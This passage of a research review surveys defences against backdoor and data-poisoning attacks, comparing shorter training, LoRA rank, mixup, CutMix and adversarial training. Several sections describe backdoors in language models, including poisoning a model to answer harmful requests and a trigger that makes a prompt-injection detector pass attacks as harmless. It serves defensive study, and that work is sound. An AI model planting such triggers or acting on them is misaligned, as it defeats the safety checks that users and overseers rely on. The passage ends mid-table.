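Fine-tuning on clean data worked much better than any of the regularizers. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned networks on a trusted dataset about a quarter the size of the poisoned one. Afterward, attack success in the main comparison was at most 18% and mostly below 10%. Clean accuracy barely changed.

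### Moderate fitting in language models

Shorter training looks more promising in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), where Zhu, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, to classify movie reviews, news stories and offensive posts. They describe two phases of training. In the "moderate-fitting" phase, the model learns features that most examples share. In the later overfitting phase, it also learns rare ones, including the trigger. If training never gets past the first phase, the model should learn its task but not the backdoor.

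The researchers tried to keep it there by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or restricting how the model can change. To restrict the changes, they froze the pretrained model and trained a small add-on, a common way to save memory. Standard add-ons still learned the triggers, so the researchers made all of the add-on's parameters depend on a shared bottleneck of between 1 and 256 numbers.

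With one type of add-on, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the success rate of a nonsense-word trigger on movie reviews from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Since the model gets about 6% of ordinary reviews wrong anyway, an 8.1% success rate means the backdoor was almost absent.

Other triggers were harder to stop. The table shows results on movie reviews at the loosest and tightest settings for two triggers, a fixed sentence added to the text and a rewrite of the text in the style of the Bible.

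| Restriction | Fixed sentence: attack success | Fixed sentence: clean accuracy | Bible style: attack success | Bible style: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck from 32 to 1 | 100% → 42.2% | 94.6% → 92.8% | 86.0% → 60.9% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
| Epochs from 15 to 1 | 100% → 35.2% | 94.6% → 90.8% | 87.3% → 61.8% | 94.3% → 93.8% |
| Learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁷ | 100% → 60.8% | 94.8% → 91.6% | 86.2% → 42.2% | 94.2% → 91.8% |

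Some of the Bible-style trigger's remaining success may be ordinary error, because rewriting a review can obscure its meaning. But training for less time or at a lower learning rate also did little against a sentence-structure trigger in the news stories. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this trigger changes the text so much that the model learns it easily. Poisoning more of the data also weakened the protection. With the tightest bottleneck, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% increased the sentence-structure trigger's success on movie reviews from 42% to 66%.

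The two-phase account seems to contradict the finding that networks learn triggers first. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining and low learning rates. Li and colleagues trained their image classifiers from scratch, whereas a pretrained model already has features for ordinary inputs and needs only a small adjustment to use them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning VGG16, a pretrained image classifier, on CIFAR-10. At a low learning rate, it learned the ordinary classes in the first few epochs while a patch trigger's success rate stayed low. The same approach failed against a pattern blended into the whole image.

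Truong and colleagues also used pretrained networks, but trained them for 15 epochs or more. Zhu and colleagues often needed to stop after one or two epochs, before clean accuracy peaked, which is earlier than a standard early-stopping rule would end training.

Engineers will also find it hard to know how tight the restriction should be. They can't measure the success of a trigger they don't know about, and clean accuracy, which they can measure, changes little across most of the range. When Zhu and colleagues compared their approach with other defenses, they used results from the tight bottleneck for the fixed-sentence trigger and from the low learning rate for the Bible-style trigger, a choice that a defender can't make without knowing the attack.

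Shorter training can also reduce accuracy on rare kinds of data by more than average accuracy shows. Zhu and colleagues mixed 464 news stories into 6,920 movie reviews and trained one model on both tasks. Cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 93.7% on the reviews and from 92.8% to 83.9% on the news stories. Moderate fitting suppresses rare patterns in general, including some that may be legitimate.

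### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is now the most common way to fine-tune a language model cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix and learns a change to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

The rank r is the number of rows in A (and columns in B). A lower rank allows fewer independent changes, so LoRA restricts capacity as a side effect of saving memory. Zhu and colleagues found that standard LoRA did not stop their attacks, though newer work suggests that it offers slight protection.

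In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a low rank leaves fewer directions in which the weights can respond to a trigger separately from the ordinary task. On BERT-large, a language model from 2018, rank-8 LoRA resisted a trigger better than full fine-tuning on most of six tasks, by up to 30%. But low-rank LoRA was trained with a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning or high-rank LoRA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

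LoRA's advantage was much smaller on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a more recent model. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of its training data with three attacks meant to make it answer harmful requests. Attack success was 91%, 93% and 87% with full fine-tuning, and 85%, 89% and 85% with LoRA. The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests a test of 99 prompts and gaps of only six, four and two prompts. However, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when the researchers flipped training labels at random.

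Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested the effect of rank by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to detect prompt injections (text that tries to hijack an AI system's instructions). The trigger, a reference to a technical standard, made the detector label an attack as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean inputs was about 95% to 97% at every rank.

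The gap between 53% and 100% reflects a small difference in the number of poisoned examples needed. At rank 16, about 19 were enough to reach 53%, so halving the rank meant the attacker needed roughly six more. Model size mattered more. With five poisoned examples, the attack never worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but worked 58% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version. LoRA has its own dropout setting, which Lelle left at zero in the standard configuration, so a direct test of dropout would have been easy to add.

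A low rank can also make an existing backdoor harder to remove. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on clean data with LoRA often leaves a pretrained model's backdoor in place, while full fine-tuning removes more of it. A low rank therefore helps a little when the base model is trusted and the new data may be poisoned. If the data is trustworthy but the model came from an unknown source, full fine-tuning is the better choice.

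## Which data augmentations disrupt a trigger, and which leave it intact?

Data augmentation randomly alters training images each time the network sees them, so that it learns to recognize a bird even when the bird faces the other way or sits off-center. The same alterations can damage a trigger, but if an augmentation weakens the trigger and the attacker's label by the same amount, the network can still learn the link between them. CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another, has worked best against small patch triggers. Mixup, which blends two whole images, is less reliable. No common augmentation works against every kind of trigger.

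### What happens to a patched image

Suppose an attacker adds a 4×4 patch to one corner of a real CIFAR-10 bird and leaves the label "bird" alone.

A flip moves the patch to the opposite corner. A random crop shifts the image by a few pixels and may push part of the patch out of the frame. Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square, which may hide the patch. The label is still "bird" in all three cases.

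Mixup changes the label too. It takes two training images, x₁ and x₂, with labels y₁ and y₂, and averages both:

new image = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

new label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the weight decay penalty. If x₁ is the patched bird, x₂ is a deer and λ is 0.75, the result is a bird with a faint deer over it. The patch has 75% of its original contrast, and the label is 75% bird and 25% deer.

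CutMix replaces a rectangle of the first image with the same rectangle of the second:

new image = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

new label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

M is a grid of ones with zeros inside a randomly placed box, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is the share of the picture outside the box. With λ at 0.75, a 16×16 square from the deer image covers a quarter of the bird image. The label is again 75% bird, but the trigger patch keeps its full contrast unless the box overlaps it.

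### Flips and crops

Flips and crops mainly affect triggers that depend on their position. They disabled Turner and colleagues' one-corner patch but not the four-corner version, and geometry explains much of the difference. The crops shifted the image by up to two pixels. If every shift from −2 to 2 is equally likely, a patch in one corner stays whole for three of the five shifts along each axis, or 36% of the time. With a patch in every corner, at least one always stays whole. The four-corner trigger became stronger with augmentation, and Turner and colleagues suggest this is because augmentation makes ordinary images harder to classify, so the network relies more on any trigger that survives.

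Position matters even more when an attack has many target classes and the location of a small block helps determine which one applies, as in *SFIBA* (2025). Flips and shifts could make the blocks for different classes overlap, so the attack leaves empty space around each one.

Other researchers have altered the *test* images instead, as a defense. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports that flipping the test images cut the success rate of a blended trigger from 100% to 0.9%. Flipping did nothing against the trigger of Turner and colleagues, which is symmetric, but shrinking the images and padding their edges cut that attack's success rate from 95.6% to 3.7%. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports the same weakness against symmetric triggers. These results don't carry over directly to augmentation during training, because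 a network trained with flips sees the trigger in both orientations, while one trained only on unflipped triggers may fail to recognize a flipped one.

In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a range of augmentations on triggered CIFAR-10 test images, including rotation, noise, blur, color changes and Cutout. Each one's effect varied widely across three attacks, and none stopped all three. Cropping to half of the image, enlarging the crop and flipping it upside down worked comparatively well, but this is a much harsher change than most engineers would use on photographs.

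### Patches under mixup and CutMix

The main tests of mixup and CutMix against triggers come from one research group. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a 4×4 patch to either 10% or all of the 5,000 images in one class, leaving the labels correct. They then measured how often the patch made the network assign images from another class to the patched class. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 20 runs per setting instead of four.

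| Training method | All patched: attack success, 2020 | All patched: attack success, 2021 | 10% patched: attack success, 2020 | 10% patched: attack success, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

CutMix helped in every case. Mixup had no effect when the whole class carried the patch, but in the larger experiment it roughly halved attack success when only a tenth of the class carried it. The methods rank in the same order in both sets of results, but the size of the effect differs. The 2021 figures deserve more weight because the others average only four runs with randomly chosen classes, which can easily give an unusual result.

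*Survey* (2021), a review of image-mixing methods, describes backdoor attacks as ineffective against models trained with CutMix and mixup. This claim overstates the protection CutMix gives, and it is wrong for mixup when the attacker adds the trigger patch to every image in the class.

The 2020 paper also reports that CutMix raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, but the poison had already damaged the network that scored 85%. When every training bird carries the patch, the network can identify birds by the patch alone and then fails on ordinary birds at test time. Birds make up a tenth of the test set, so failing on all of them lowers accuracy by almost ten points. Turner and colleagues saw the same failure when they poisoned an entire class. With only 10% of the class patched, clean accuracy was 94% without CutMix and 95% with it, so the ordinary benefit was about one point. The 2021 results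 are similar, at 94.3% and 95.1%.

Defenses don't usually improve clean accuracy, even slightly. In the same 2021 experiment, two defenses that try to find and remove poisoned images lowered it to 92.3% and 89.4%, and the attack still worked 48.3% and 44.0% of the time.

The 2021 paper also tested two subtler attacks, again with correct labels. Turner and colleagues' attack, which distorts images before adding the patch, fell from 65% success to 25% with mixup and 15% with CutMix. A hidden-trigger attack, which alters training images so that the visible patch need not appear until test time, fell from 60% to 20% with mixup and 10% with CutMix. Each figure is an average of 20 runs and a multiple of five points, so the 10-point gap between mixup and CutMix may reflect a difference of only two runs.

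### Does CutMix work by cutting up the patch?

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works because it can cut the patch apart. To calculate how often this would happen, suppose the patch occupies a 4×4 corner of a 32×32 image. The CutMix box is equally likely to be centered anywhere in the image. Before clipping, it covers a share u of the image's area, with all values of u from 0 to 1 equally likely. Any part of the box that extends past the image's edge is clipped.

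The box has sides of 32√u pixels. Along one axis, it reaches the edge and covers the whole patch if its center lies within half a side, 16√u pixels, of that edge. This happens with probability 16√u/32, or √u/2. The box must do this along both axes, which has probability u/4. Averaging over u gives 1/8, or about 12% after a small correction for boxes too small to cover the patch.

For the box to touch the patch at all, its center can be four pixels farther away. The probability becomes

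(1/8 + √u/2)²

which averages about 22%. The patch therefore survives completely intact about 78% of the time.

The 2021 experiment placed the patch at a random position in each image, which makes it easier to hit. The same calculation then gives a chance of about 26% that the patch is fully covered and 45% that it is at least partly covered, so it stays intact more than half the time.

The patch survives CutMix too often for cutting to be the whole explanation. With all 5,000 images patched, an average pass through the data would still show the network about 2,750 of them with the patch untouched. In ordinary training, 500 patched images were enough for 45.6% attack success, but with CutMix the attack on the fully patched class worked only 14.1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the 500 patched images came with 4,500 unpatched ones from the same class. CutMix partly reduces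 this difference by covering some patches completely, which produces birds without patches. Borgnia and colleagues mention this effect, and it probably explains part of the recovery in clean accuracy.

The mixed labels may explain more. Under mixup, the patch's contrast always matches the bird's share of the label, so if every bird image carries the patch, the network can fit the bird part of every label from the patch alone. Under CutMix, a surviving patch has full contrast whether the label is 30% bird or 95% bird. To predict the label accurately, the network has to estimate how much of the picture shows a bird. A patched frog image at test time contains no bird, so a network that has learned to make this estimate should tend to ignore the patch.

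The mixed labels also make the network less confident, but that probably matters less. When a corner patch stays on its original image, "bird" makes up about 70% of the label on average, so it is still the best guess from the patch alone. Label smoothing reduces confidence in a similar way, and it gave almost no protection in the test described earlier.

Mixup's partial success with 10% of the class patched fits this account reasonably well. Most bird images then have no patch, so the network has to learn what birds look like anyway. The patch is an extra clue for a few images, but the network can fit their labels without it.

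The account also suggests a limit, because it assumes that the patched images really show birds. In a dirty-label attack, only the patch distinguishes a frog labeled "bird" from an ordinary frog. Estimating how much of a bird is visible would not help the network fit that label, so training would still strongly favor learning the trigger. The experiments of Borgnia and colleagues don't cover this case. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox, nonetheless offers CutMix as a general way to suppress poison during training.

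### Evidence from self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled images, provides a more direct test of the mechanism. A common method is to make two augmented versions of each image and train the network to recognize that they belong together. Engineers then train a small classifier on the learned features. An attacker can paste a trigger onto unlabeled images of, say, Rottweilers, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with Rottweilers.

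Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, studied this attack on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes. They poisoned half of one class, around 650 images, by adding a patch that covered about 5% of each picture. They then used i-CutMix, a version of CutMix for unlabeled data that replaces class labels with the identity of each source image, so a composite might count as 75% image A and 25% image B.

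For a vision transformer trained with the self-supervised method MoCo-v3, i-CutMix reduced attack success from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. It raised accuracy by the same amount on unpoisoned data, so this gain does not come from repairing poison damage, unlike the nine-point gain in the CIFAR-10 experiment. For a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL, another self-supervised method, attack success fell from 42.0% to 7.4%, but clean accuracy rose by only half a point. The backdoor did not disappear in either case, since attack success remained above the roughly 0.5% of patched images that unpoisoned models mistook for the target class.

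Tejankar and colleagues then changed one part of i-CutMix at a time, using the vision transformer and the Rottweiler class. They counted how many of the 4,950 patched images from other classes the classifier labeled "Rottweiler".

| Training method | Patched images labeled "Rottweiler" | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No i-CutMix | 1,412 | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Full i-CutMix | 268 | 5.4% | 75.6% |
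| Pasted crops without mixed labels | 104 | 2.1% | 71.4% |
| Black box instead of a crop | 1,333 | 26.9% | 71.5% |
| Random noise instead of a crop | 1,480 | 29.9% | 70.5% |

The black box, which is effectively Cutout, can hide the trigger just as a crop can, but it made almost no difference. Covering the patch therefore cannot explain the protection in this experiment, and the pasted material has to come from another image for the augmentation to work.

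The attack was weaker without mixed labels, although they accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. This is a problem for the explanation based on label shares, at least in self-supervised learning. Tejankar and colleagues believe that pasted crops teach the network to use the whole image instead of relying on a small region. To test this, they measured how strongly individual patches of clean images changed the network's grouping of other images. The total effect fell by 45% in the vision transformer and by 71% in the ResNet-18.

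CutMix can also move the trigger into another image, since a crop from a poisoned Rottweiler photo may carry the patch onto a photo of a laptop. With mixed labels, the composite still counts partly as the Rottweiler image, but without them it counts entirely as the laptop, which directly weakens the trigger's association with Rottweilers. This could explain why attack success fell further when Tejankar and colleagues removed the mixed labels. No equivalent test on labeled data separates the two effects, and the experiment covered only one target class, so their balance could differ elsewhere.

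In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) also found that i-CutMix greatly weakened a patch attack on the same dataset and class. Both groups got better results by combining i-CutMix with a defense that finds and removes poisoned images. The combination helps because i-CutMix weakens the influence of any poisoned images that the defense misses.

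### Triggers that cover the image or move around

CutMix's advantage over mixup depends on the trigger being small. Suppose the trigger is a faint pattern of stripes across a whole bird image. If CutMix replaces a quarter of that image with part of a clean deer image, the stripes cover 75% of the result and the label is 75% bird. The trigger's area matches the bird's share of the label, much as a patch's contrast does under mixup, so the network could again predict the label from the trigger. This is a geometric argument, which the patch experiments of Borgnia and colleagues do not test.

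In semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled images with many unlabeled ones, the network typically guesses a label from a lightly augmented image and then learns to give the same answer for a heavily augmented version. A trigger is useful to the attacker only if it survives both augmentations. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that these augmentations easily remove small white squares and pasted image fragments. The successful triggers are repetitive patterns that span the whole picture, so any large enough piece still contains the pattern.

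Wang and colleagues' defense against such triggers includes a modified form of mixup that blends each unlabeled image with a trusted labeled image and always gives the trusted image at least half of the weight. If a poisoned bird image is mixed with a trusted horse image, the trigger appears with a label that is at least half horse. They argue that this ties the trigger to every class and so weakens its link to any one of them.

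However, the trusted image is a horse in one mixture and a ship in the next. If λ is drawn uniformly and then replaced by the larger of λ and 1 − λ, the trusted image has an average weight of 75%. With ten equally common classes, the trigger appears with an average label of 32.5% for bird (25% from the poisoned image and 7.5% from trusted birds) and 7.5% for each other class. The method therefore weakens the association between the trigger and "bird", but "bird" is still by far the best guess.

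The full defense lowered average attack success from 84.7% to 1.8%, but mixup probably contributed little to this reduction. Wang and colleagues report that their other two components, a blur filter and a loss that trains the network to recognize which classes an image does *not* belong to, had already reduced attack success from 90% to 1%. They added mixup mainly to recover the clean accuracy lost by using those components.

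A warping trigger bends the whole image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Flips and small shifts leave most of the bending in place, and CutMix removes it only inside the pasted box. Warping is similar to full-image stripes in that both cover the whole image, although direct tests of CutMix against warping are hard to find. Rotations and stretches might interfere more because they distort the image in a similar way.

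Flips and crops do little to disrupt a trigger that already appears in random places, since the network must learn to recognize it anywhere. CutMix can still disrupt such a trigger, and it gave its strongest results in a 2021 experiment by Borgnia and colleagues that used randomly placed patches. CutMix's effect on a small trigger therefore seems to depend more on the trigger's size than on whether its position is fixed.

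### Using augmentation to erase a backdoor

Augmentation might also help to remove a backdoor that a network has already learned. According to *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024), the ideal fix would be to fine-tune the network on images that contain the trigger but have their correct labels. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make such images, so the paper's method uses mixup on clean images instead.

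An earlier comparison gives reason to doubt that mixup alone is enough. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) planted six backdoors in small image classifiers and tried to erase them by fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training data. One version used mixup and another used Cutout with 3×3 squares. Their standard fine-tuning also augmented the data, using flips, crops and Cutout with 9×9 squares.

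| Trigger | Attack success before | After standard fine-tuning | After mixup | After 3×3 Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 100% | 17.2% | 68.2% | 28.2% |
| Patch optimized for the network | 100% | 71.8% | 96.2% | 50.2% |
| Noise blended into the whole image | 100% | 36.6% | 99.1% | 15.3% |
| Patch on distorted, correctly labeled images | 99.2% | 75.1% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Stripes across the whole image | 99.9% | 9.2% | 52.1% | 100% |
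| Reflection across the whole image | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 91.9% |
| Average | 99.0% | 37.4% | 69.7% | 59.8% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.6% with standard fine-tuning, 77.9% with mixup and 81.5% with 3×3 Cutout. On average, mixup was worse than standard fine-tuning on both measures.

Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude that these augmentations work only when the altered images resemble the trigger. This makes sense because a clean image that contains something like the trigger and has the correct label is close to ideal for removing the backdoor. Mixup blends two images, which looks much like adding a reflection, and it nearly eliminated the reflection backdoor. Cutout adds small squares that look somewhat like a checkerboard patch, and it reduced that attack's success rate to 28.2%. The researchers suggest that even the black borders left by random crops may help against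 a black-and-white patch.

An augmentation's resemblance to the trigger may help, but it does not reliably predict the other results in the table. Mixup left the blended-noise attack at 99.1%, although both mix a second picture into the first. Cutout reduced that attack to 15.3%, although a small blank square looks nothing like noise spread over an entire image. The experiment also has no version without augmentation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning on clean data alone.

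Erasing a backdoor, unlike preventing one, involves training without poisoned images, so mixup cannot preserve the link between a faded trigger and a faded label. Its poor results at erasure must have another cause. Blended clean images may rarely activate the features that detect the trigger, so training would change those features little.

Pal and colleagues discard the original labels and use the already backdoored network to assign new ones. Without augmentation, the network gives poisoned images the attacker's label again. Cropping and flipping the images first makes the network less likely to detect the trigger, but it also makes the new labels less accurate, so they do this for only part of the data.

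### Text augmentation

Almost all of this evidence concerns images, and the methods do not transfer easily to language models because text has no direct equivalent of flipping or fading an image. Replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing might remove a rare trigger phrase, but would be less likely to remove a trigger based on style or subject. Automatic paraphrasing might also preserve a trigger that is an unusual name, much as cropping an image can leave a trigger patch intact.

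The closest language-model work studies augmentation as a tool for the attacker. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) considers an attacker who controls training and joins several examples into one longer text, on the reasoning that the context around poisoned data affects how strongly a model learns the backdoor and how well the backdoor resists removal. An attacker who only supplies poisoned text has to accept whatever augmentation the engineer chooses, and the effect of ordinary text augmentation on that kind of attack remains largely untested.

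## Does adversarial training make triggers easier to learn?

Adversarial training searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains on the result, whereas ordinary augmentation changes images at random. Engineers use it to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly at test time to cause a mistake, without changing the training data. The usual form of adversarial training makes small patch triggers easier to learn, but it can block faint triggers that cover the whole image. A less common form, which moves pixels around, blocks patch triggers. Both forms greatly reduce accuracy on clean photographs.

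### Training on the worst nearby image

Adversarial training chooses the parameters θ by solving

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ᵢ in B(xᵢ) of loss(f_θ(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) ]

B(x) is the set of altered versions of image x that the engineer wants the network to withstand, all of which keep the label y. The inner maximization finds the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to lower the loss on that version.

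Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is too hard, so most engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back into B if it has left, and repeats this several times.

B is usually an L∞ limit, which lets each pixel value change by at most ε. For photographs, ε is often 8 on the 0–255 scale. An L2 limit caps the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spatial adversarial training moves pixels a short distance without changing their values.

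### Why a patch can benefit

The following example is invented. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Under an L∞ limit, the worst alteration shifts every pixel by ε against the correct answer. If a feature normally shifts a pixel by s levels toward its class, each unit of weight on that pixel is then worth

s − ε

Suppose ε is 8, meaning the adversary can shift each pixel by up to 8 levels. A faint feather texture that shifts pixels by 5 levels is then worth 5 − 8 = −3, so the classifier does better by ignoring it. A patch that shifts pixels by 100 levels is still worth 92. This should push a network that could have recognized birds by their texture toward using the patch. The same arithmetic suggests that a faint trigger that shifts every pixel by 5 levels should also become useless.

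### Evidence that adversarial training helps the attacker

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They put a small patch in the corner of half of the target class's images (5% of CIFAR-10) and left the labels correct. The L∞ limit on adversarial changes was 8 brightness levels per pixel for photographs and 0.3 of the full brightness range for digits.

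| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The attacker also needed far fewer poisoned images under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 500 patched images gave 88.9% attack success, a higher rate than 2,500 patched images gave under ordinary training. Even a single-pixel trigger worked 69.8% of the time, compared with 31.1% under ordinary training.

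In supplementary tests, Weng and colleagues found nearly the same effect with an L2 limit, and doubling the network's width made little difference. A method that uses less compute, taking a single gradient step instead of several, had a smaller effect, with attack success of 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.8% on ImageNet.

They attribute the effect to the features the network uses. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, followed visible shapes more closely in the adversarially trained network. One NeurIPS reviewer found this explanation too weak because it rested on a single image. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks rely on different features and so learn triggers more readily when those triggers agree with the label.

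The narrower claim fits the data better. Weng and colleagues' dirty-label patch already worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training, so adversarial training could not raise its success rate. They also found that adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network raised attack success from 64.1% to 99.6% without making the network any more robust to adversarial examples, so robustness is not the only factor that affects attack success.

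A trigger that is easier to learn may also be easier to remove. Weng and colleagues tried a cleanup method that reconstructs likely triggers from the network and then trains it to ignore them. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, the method cut attack success from 99.7% to 39.3% after ordinary training, and from 92.7% to 1.2% after adversarial training. However, the ordinarily trained network had learned from mislabeled images and the adversarially trained one from correctly labeled images, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

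### Matching the alteration to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested more kinds of alteration and trigger. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they found that spatial adversarial training stopped patch triggers and that L∞ training stopped a trigger made by blending a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. They also compared each method with random alterations that reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

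| Trigger | Training | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | Ordinary | 100% | 94.8% |
| 3×3 patch | Worst-case pixel movement | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| 3×3 patch | Random pixel movement | 45.0% | 83.7% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Blended picture | Worst-case change in pixel values, up to 4 levels | 4.6% | 87.2% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 56.9% | 86.9% |

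Swapping the two methods gave much worse results. L∞ training with a limit of 12 levels left the patch's success rate at 100%, and spatial training only reduced the blended picture's to about 80%. Moving pixels scrambles a tiny checkerboard but leaves most of a large picture recognizable, while small changes in pixel value disrupt the large picture but leave the checkerboard recognizable.

The 2023 journal version by Gao and colleagues supports this account with stronger triggers. Training with an L∞ limit of 8 levels almost eliminated the blended trigger when the Hello Kitty picture made up 15% or less of the mixture, but only reduced its success at 20%. Spatial training worked against most dirty-label patch attacks until the poisoning rate reached 10%. Mixup and CutMix did poorly against dirty-label patches, as one would expect of CutMix if it relies on the patched images really showing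 the target class.

The type of alteration therefore explains much of the disagreement with Weng and colleagues, who tested mainly patches and limits on pixel values. An engineer who adopts adversarial training for its usual purpose will probably choose an L∞ limit, which makes patches easier to learn. Choosing spatial training to stop patches would be a deliberate defense rather than incidental resistance.

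Defenders rarely know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of alteration. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. Few engineers would accept that loss without a specific reason to expect an attack. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues replaced a tenth of the worst-case alteration with a random one, which recovered one or two points of accuracy and barely changed the protection.

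### Perturbation size and norm

Gao and colleagues also argue that Weng and colleagues overlooked the size of the alteration. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, L∞ training made a patch more successful up to a limit of 12 levels, but at 16 levels attack success fell almost to zero and clean accuracy was only about 70%.

The size of the change alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Weng and colleagues also tried 16 levels on CIFAR-10 and the attack still worked 100% of the time. They used a different network and poisoned 2,500 images, while Gao and colleagues poisoned 250. A change of 16 levels is too small to erase a high-contrast patch. Perhaps training became so difficult that Gao and colleagues' network failed to learn the trigger from only 250 poisoned images, but neither group tested this.

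The choice between L∞ and L2 matters much less. In the two studies, neither limit stopped patches at moderate sizes, but Gao and colleagues found that both stopped the blended picture.

### What theory predicts

According to *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training should work if adding the trigger is one of the alterations in B. Suppose the attacker has labeled some patched frogs "bird". The network is then trained to call those frogs birds, but also to classify every clean frog correctly after any alteration in B, including adding the patch, and it can't do both. The paper proves that, with enough data and a model class of limited complexity, minimizing the worst-case loss will either produce a network that resists the trigger or leave the loss suspiciously high.

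*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis that uses the same theory, gives results for four levels of poisoning. The backdoor worked 100% of the time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. The worst-case training loss rose from 0.09 with no poison to 0.41 at the highest level, which would have been a warning sign to the engineer.

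The condition also helps explain why Weng and colleagues found the opposite on handwritten digits. A bright patch on a black background changes pixels by much more than 0.3 of the brightness range, so it probably fell outside the range of changes their network learned to resist.

Networks can still learn some small triggers under L∞ adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, an attack whose trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made three network designs much more robust to ordinary adversarial examples but did not reduce Grond's success in any of them. Part of the reason may be that the proof assumes the learner finds the worst alteration, while PGD only approximates it.

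A more general theorem does not settle the dispute. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors used as watermarks, which let owners prove that a model is theirs. It proves that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark that others cannot remove, a defense against adversarial examples, or an attack that defeats every defender with similar resources. Some tasks allow both a watermark and a defense, so the theorem does not imply a tradeoff between the two kinds of robustness. It also concerns triggers that look like ordinary data, and a checkerboard patch does not.

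### Training on simulated poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts the min-max idea to poisoning. Its method imitates a poisoning attack on part of each batch and trains the network to give the correct answers anyway. Because the method is designed as a defense against poisoning, we can infer little about ordinary adversarial training from its success.

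The experiments on patch triggers compared several ways of choosing patches to paste onto the training images. The attacker had already added its own 4×4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, to 5% of CIFAR-10.

| Patches pasted during training | Checkerboard: attack success | Logo: attack success | Clean accuracy with checkerboard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
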